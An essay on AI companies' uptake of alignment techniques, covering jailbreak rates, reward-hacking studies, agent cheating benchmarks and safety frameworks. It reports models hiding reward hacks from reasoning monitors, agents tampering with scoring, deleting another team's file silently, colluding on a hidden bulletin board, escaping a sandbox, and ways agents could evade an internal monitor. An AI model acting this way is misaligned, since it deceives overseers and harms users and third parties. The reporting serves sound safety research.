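Outside tests suggest that safeguards still vary considerably in quality. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of test results that the AI security company launched in December 2026, reported a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would get OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon. Real attempts aren't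 independent, and the rates reflect everything that protects a model, including its training to refuse, rather than the classifiers alone.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Some techniques consist of not doing something, such as not penalizing a model in training when its reasoning mentions a cheat. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning often mentions their cheating, which gives developers an easy way to catch it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). The model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and went on cheating. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly urged developers to take care to preserve their ability to monitor models' reasoning.

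Following the advice takes no extra computing, and Google agrees with it. But *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026) quotes the safety report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. As training went on, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

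Suppose the model committed 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent. If hacks rose by the full 26%, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone judging by the vocabulary of the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the harm was slight. Google knew about the warning and had a policy, but a training setup broke the policy anyway. This is an unusual cause for an unheeded warning, because nobody at Google had weighed it against cost or customers and decided to ignore it. A large developer runs many training jobs, each with its own code for what the scoring can access, so a rule of this kind needs an automatic check on every run.

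Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a broader argument about penalties, which would apply even if developers never touched the reasoning. Training often rewards an agent for finishing a task and penalizes it when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In simplified form, breaking the rule pays whenever:

(s₁ − s₀) × R > d × P

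Here s₁ is the agent's chance of finishing the task if it breaks the rule, s₀ is its chance if it doesn't, R is the reward for finishing, d is the chance that the monitor detects a violation, and P is the penalty. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time by breaking the rule and 50% otherwise, and the penalty is twice the reward. Breaking the rule then has the higher expected return if the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations. A monitor that catches 40% will deter the agent at first. But if the agent happens to find methods that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, training will reinforce them.

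Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to break the rule. This conclusion depends on the penalty and the monitor, because the agent does better by following the rule if the penalty is large enough or the monitor is hard to fool. However, a very large penalty combined with false alarms could teach an agent to avoid useful work.

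*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this, called GRAFT, that doesn't use the monitor to set penalties. The researchers attach a small set of extra parameters to the model. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, training on that attempt can change only those parameters, which the researchers delete at the end. Because flagged attempts aren't penalized, training doesn't push the model to hide its hacks. In the researchers' tests, deleting the parameters also removed hacks that the monitor couldn't detect.

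In their October 2026 study of GRAFT, Hu and colleagues used only small models and simple monitors. Nobody has yet shown that GRAFT works outside that study, so it doesn't count as a known mitigation.

### How often agents still cheat

If companies had taken up good techniques evenly, their models should cheat at similar rates. They don't. Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat in ordinary work. These are some of the results for the 20 models it has tested:

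| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating by AI agents that has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file another team was using and told nobody.

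The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Astra's 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, so it could come from cheating one time in five in a single scenario.

A model's generation, and whether it is a flagship or a cheaper version, seem to affect its score about as much as which company built it. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, even though the same company made them all with access to the same published research. Anthropic's two Opus models also differ by 10 points. These differences make it hard to read the table as a ranking of how seriously each company takes alignment.

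Greater capability could raise or lower the rates. A stronger model can more often finish a task honestly, so it has less need for shortcuts, but it may also be better at noticing loopholes or recognizing that it is being tested. Gray Swan keeps its test items out of training data by keeping them private. This prevents models from memorizing the answers, but they could still guess that they are being tested.

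Test design matters at least as much. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked all 1,518 records individually. With the basic prompt, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, and only one model never cheated. Earlier audits of similar tasks had reported rates of 0.3% and 3.4%. Adding a detailed list of forbidden behaviors and a warning that cheating meant failure reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Anyone who deploys an agent can write such a prompt for free. But four of the models cheated more with it, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system itself.

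Other agents' behavior also affects whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no record of teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with a blank record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others.

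A low score for an agent working alone may therefore be weak evidence about a team of agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in a cybersecurity test traded more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. According to Faisal, agents in the test also escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

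Who does the counting also matters. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These scores don't show which technique produced them. OpenAI's low rates could come from better monitoring in training, from training tasks that are harder to cheat on, or from a method it hasn't published. Researchers therefore can't use the tracker to find out whether anyone took up their idea, though buyers can still use it to choose a model.

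### Practices nobody uses and practices nobody has

A model can lack a good safeguard because the company doesn't use a mature practice that exists, which is an adoption problem, or because no mature practice exists, which is an innovation problem. Persuading or regulating companies helps with adoption problems, while innovation problems call for research.

The best available attempt to measure this uses company policies. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

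A company that copied the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between the median and this "peer ceiling" roughly measures the adoption problem, since at least one competitor has already made each of those commitments. The remaining 46 percentage points cover what no company has done.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Points that peers have shown to be possible | Points that no company has reached |
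|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | 25 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 | 46 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 | 53 |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 | 61 |

Governance is mostly an adoption problem. Banks and airlines worked out long ago who may stop a release and who checks that staff follow the rules. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. To appoint a risk officer, a company has to pay a salary and be willing to let that person say no. OpenAI's testers who thought the flattering GPT-4o felt wrong had no risk officer to turn to.

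Analyzing risks looks more like an innovation problem, because it requires a company to estimate how likely its model is to cause a disaster, and nobody has a reliable method for that. The problem is similar for protection against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers and they can't stop it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe open research directions for this protection instead of measures they will take.

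The last column overstates how much still has to be invented, though, because some of the points that no company has reached are existing practices that none of the twelve has adopted. For example, all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Other industries set such limits, and an AI company could set a numerical limit now, even if it couldn't yet prove that it was meeting it.

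The scores also measure what companies promise, and a company can do more or less than its framework says. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their scoring involves judgment. They found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider", which leave the company free to decide, and that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. That gives the frameworks some force, but it also gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

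*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had done what they pledged. The average was a little over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, against theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those zeros probably reflect secrecy, since a company might guard its weights well and not disclose how.

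Secrecy is a weaker excuse when a company has promised to publish something. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google released its safety report in April 2025, weeks after the model itself, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager". The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that this broke Google's promise to governments in Seoul. Whether or not it did, a company needs no scientific advance and very little money to write up tests it says it has already run.

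There is even less evidence about the use of individual techniques. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, describes a shortage of evidence about which safeguards developers use and how well they work in practice. The medical cases were better documented. Epic told researchers how many organizations ran each version of its sepsis model, but there is no comparable count of the models that any company has trained with inoculation prompts.

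### Would companies use a better technique?

People who work on alignment disagree about how much this matters. Some expect the leading companies to quickly adopt any technique that clearly works, so they think good research is what's lacking. Others expect competition to keep a good technique out of use unless a law or a large customer demands it. Much of the disagreement is about the size of what researchers call the alignment tax, meaning whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe.

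| Technique | Cost to the company | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A line in the training prompt, plus some testing | Anthropic says it uses it |
| Safety classifiers, 2025 version | About 24% more computing and some extra refusals | On Claude from May 2025; OpenAI has a similar system |
| Safety classifiers, 2026 version | About 1% more computing | Anthropic has measured it on real traffic |
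| Keeping penalties away from written reasoning | No extra computing, but a check on each training run | Google's policy, which one run broke by accident |
| GRAFT | Extra parameters and a monitor during training | Small research models only |

The table gives some support to the optimists. Anthropic adopted the nearly free technique at once and the expensive one within months, though no regulator had ordered either. But the sample is skewed in the optimists' favor, because companies announce the techniques they use and seldom mention the ones they rejected, and because Anthropic developed both versions of the classifiers itself. A better test would be whether a company adopts a technique that came from a competitor or a university and makes the product a little worse for paying users.

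OpenAI's text watermark was roughly such a test on the second count, and the company held it back for years. The classifiers are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because they inconvenience very few people, most of whom are asking about dangerous subjects, whereas a watermark affects every student who uses ChatGPT for an essay.

Competition can also lower safety standards without any company rejecting a technique. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their own models relative to competitors' models. If two companies each allow their models to be slightly riskier than the other's, both companies' models can become much riskier without either company breaking its policies.

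If Baum's argument is right, the optimists' case is harder to make. Companies still train models by rewarding results, and the techniques they have adopted so far only add a prompt or a filter. Baum thinks reward-based training is itself the problem, and asks for a method in which more training makes a model safer. Any replacement would have to make models as capable as reward-based training does, because companies sell those capabilities. Anthropic's willingness to add a sentence to a prompt is weak evidence about whether it, or any other company, would accept a new training method.

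The pessimists' case is also incomplete. They can cite unused governance practices and broken promises, but they have no good example of companies refusing an alignment technique that outsiders had shown to work on the largest models at modest cost. Such an example may not exist, or it may appear only in a company's internal messages.

### What outside assessors can check

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have been able to look inside AI companies. That month, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although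 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People with this kind of access can learn things about uptake that aren't in a published framework. For METR's October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that when they began, the system didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which models learn to reward hack. OpenAI already had the monitoring technology but hadn't applied it to those runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

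Outsiders found this adoption problem, which nobody could have spotted from OpenAI's public documents, and the company then fixed it. A similar visit could establish whether a company trains with inoculation prompts, or how often a penalty has leaked into a model's reasoning.

The assessors are more limited in what they can pass on. When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore couldn't check much of the basis for METR's conclusion. The assessors also have no power to order a change. The arrangements cover OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, but not the companies whose models did worst.

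Even assessors with full access are limited by the tests available at the time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was later found to have an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. No one knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet. An assessor at Google that day could have confirmed that the company was reading the model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but couldn't have determined how far to trust that reasoning.
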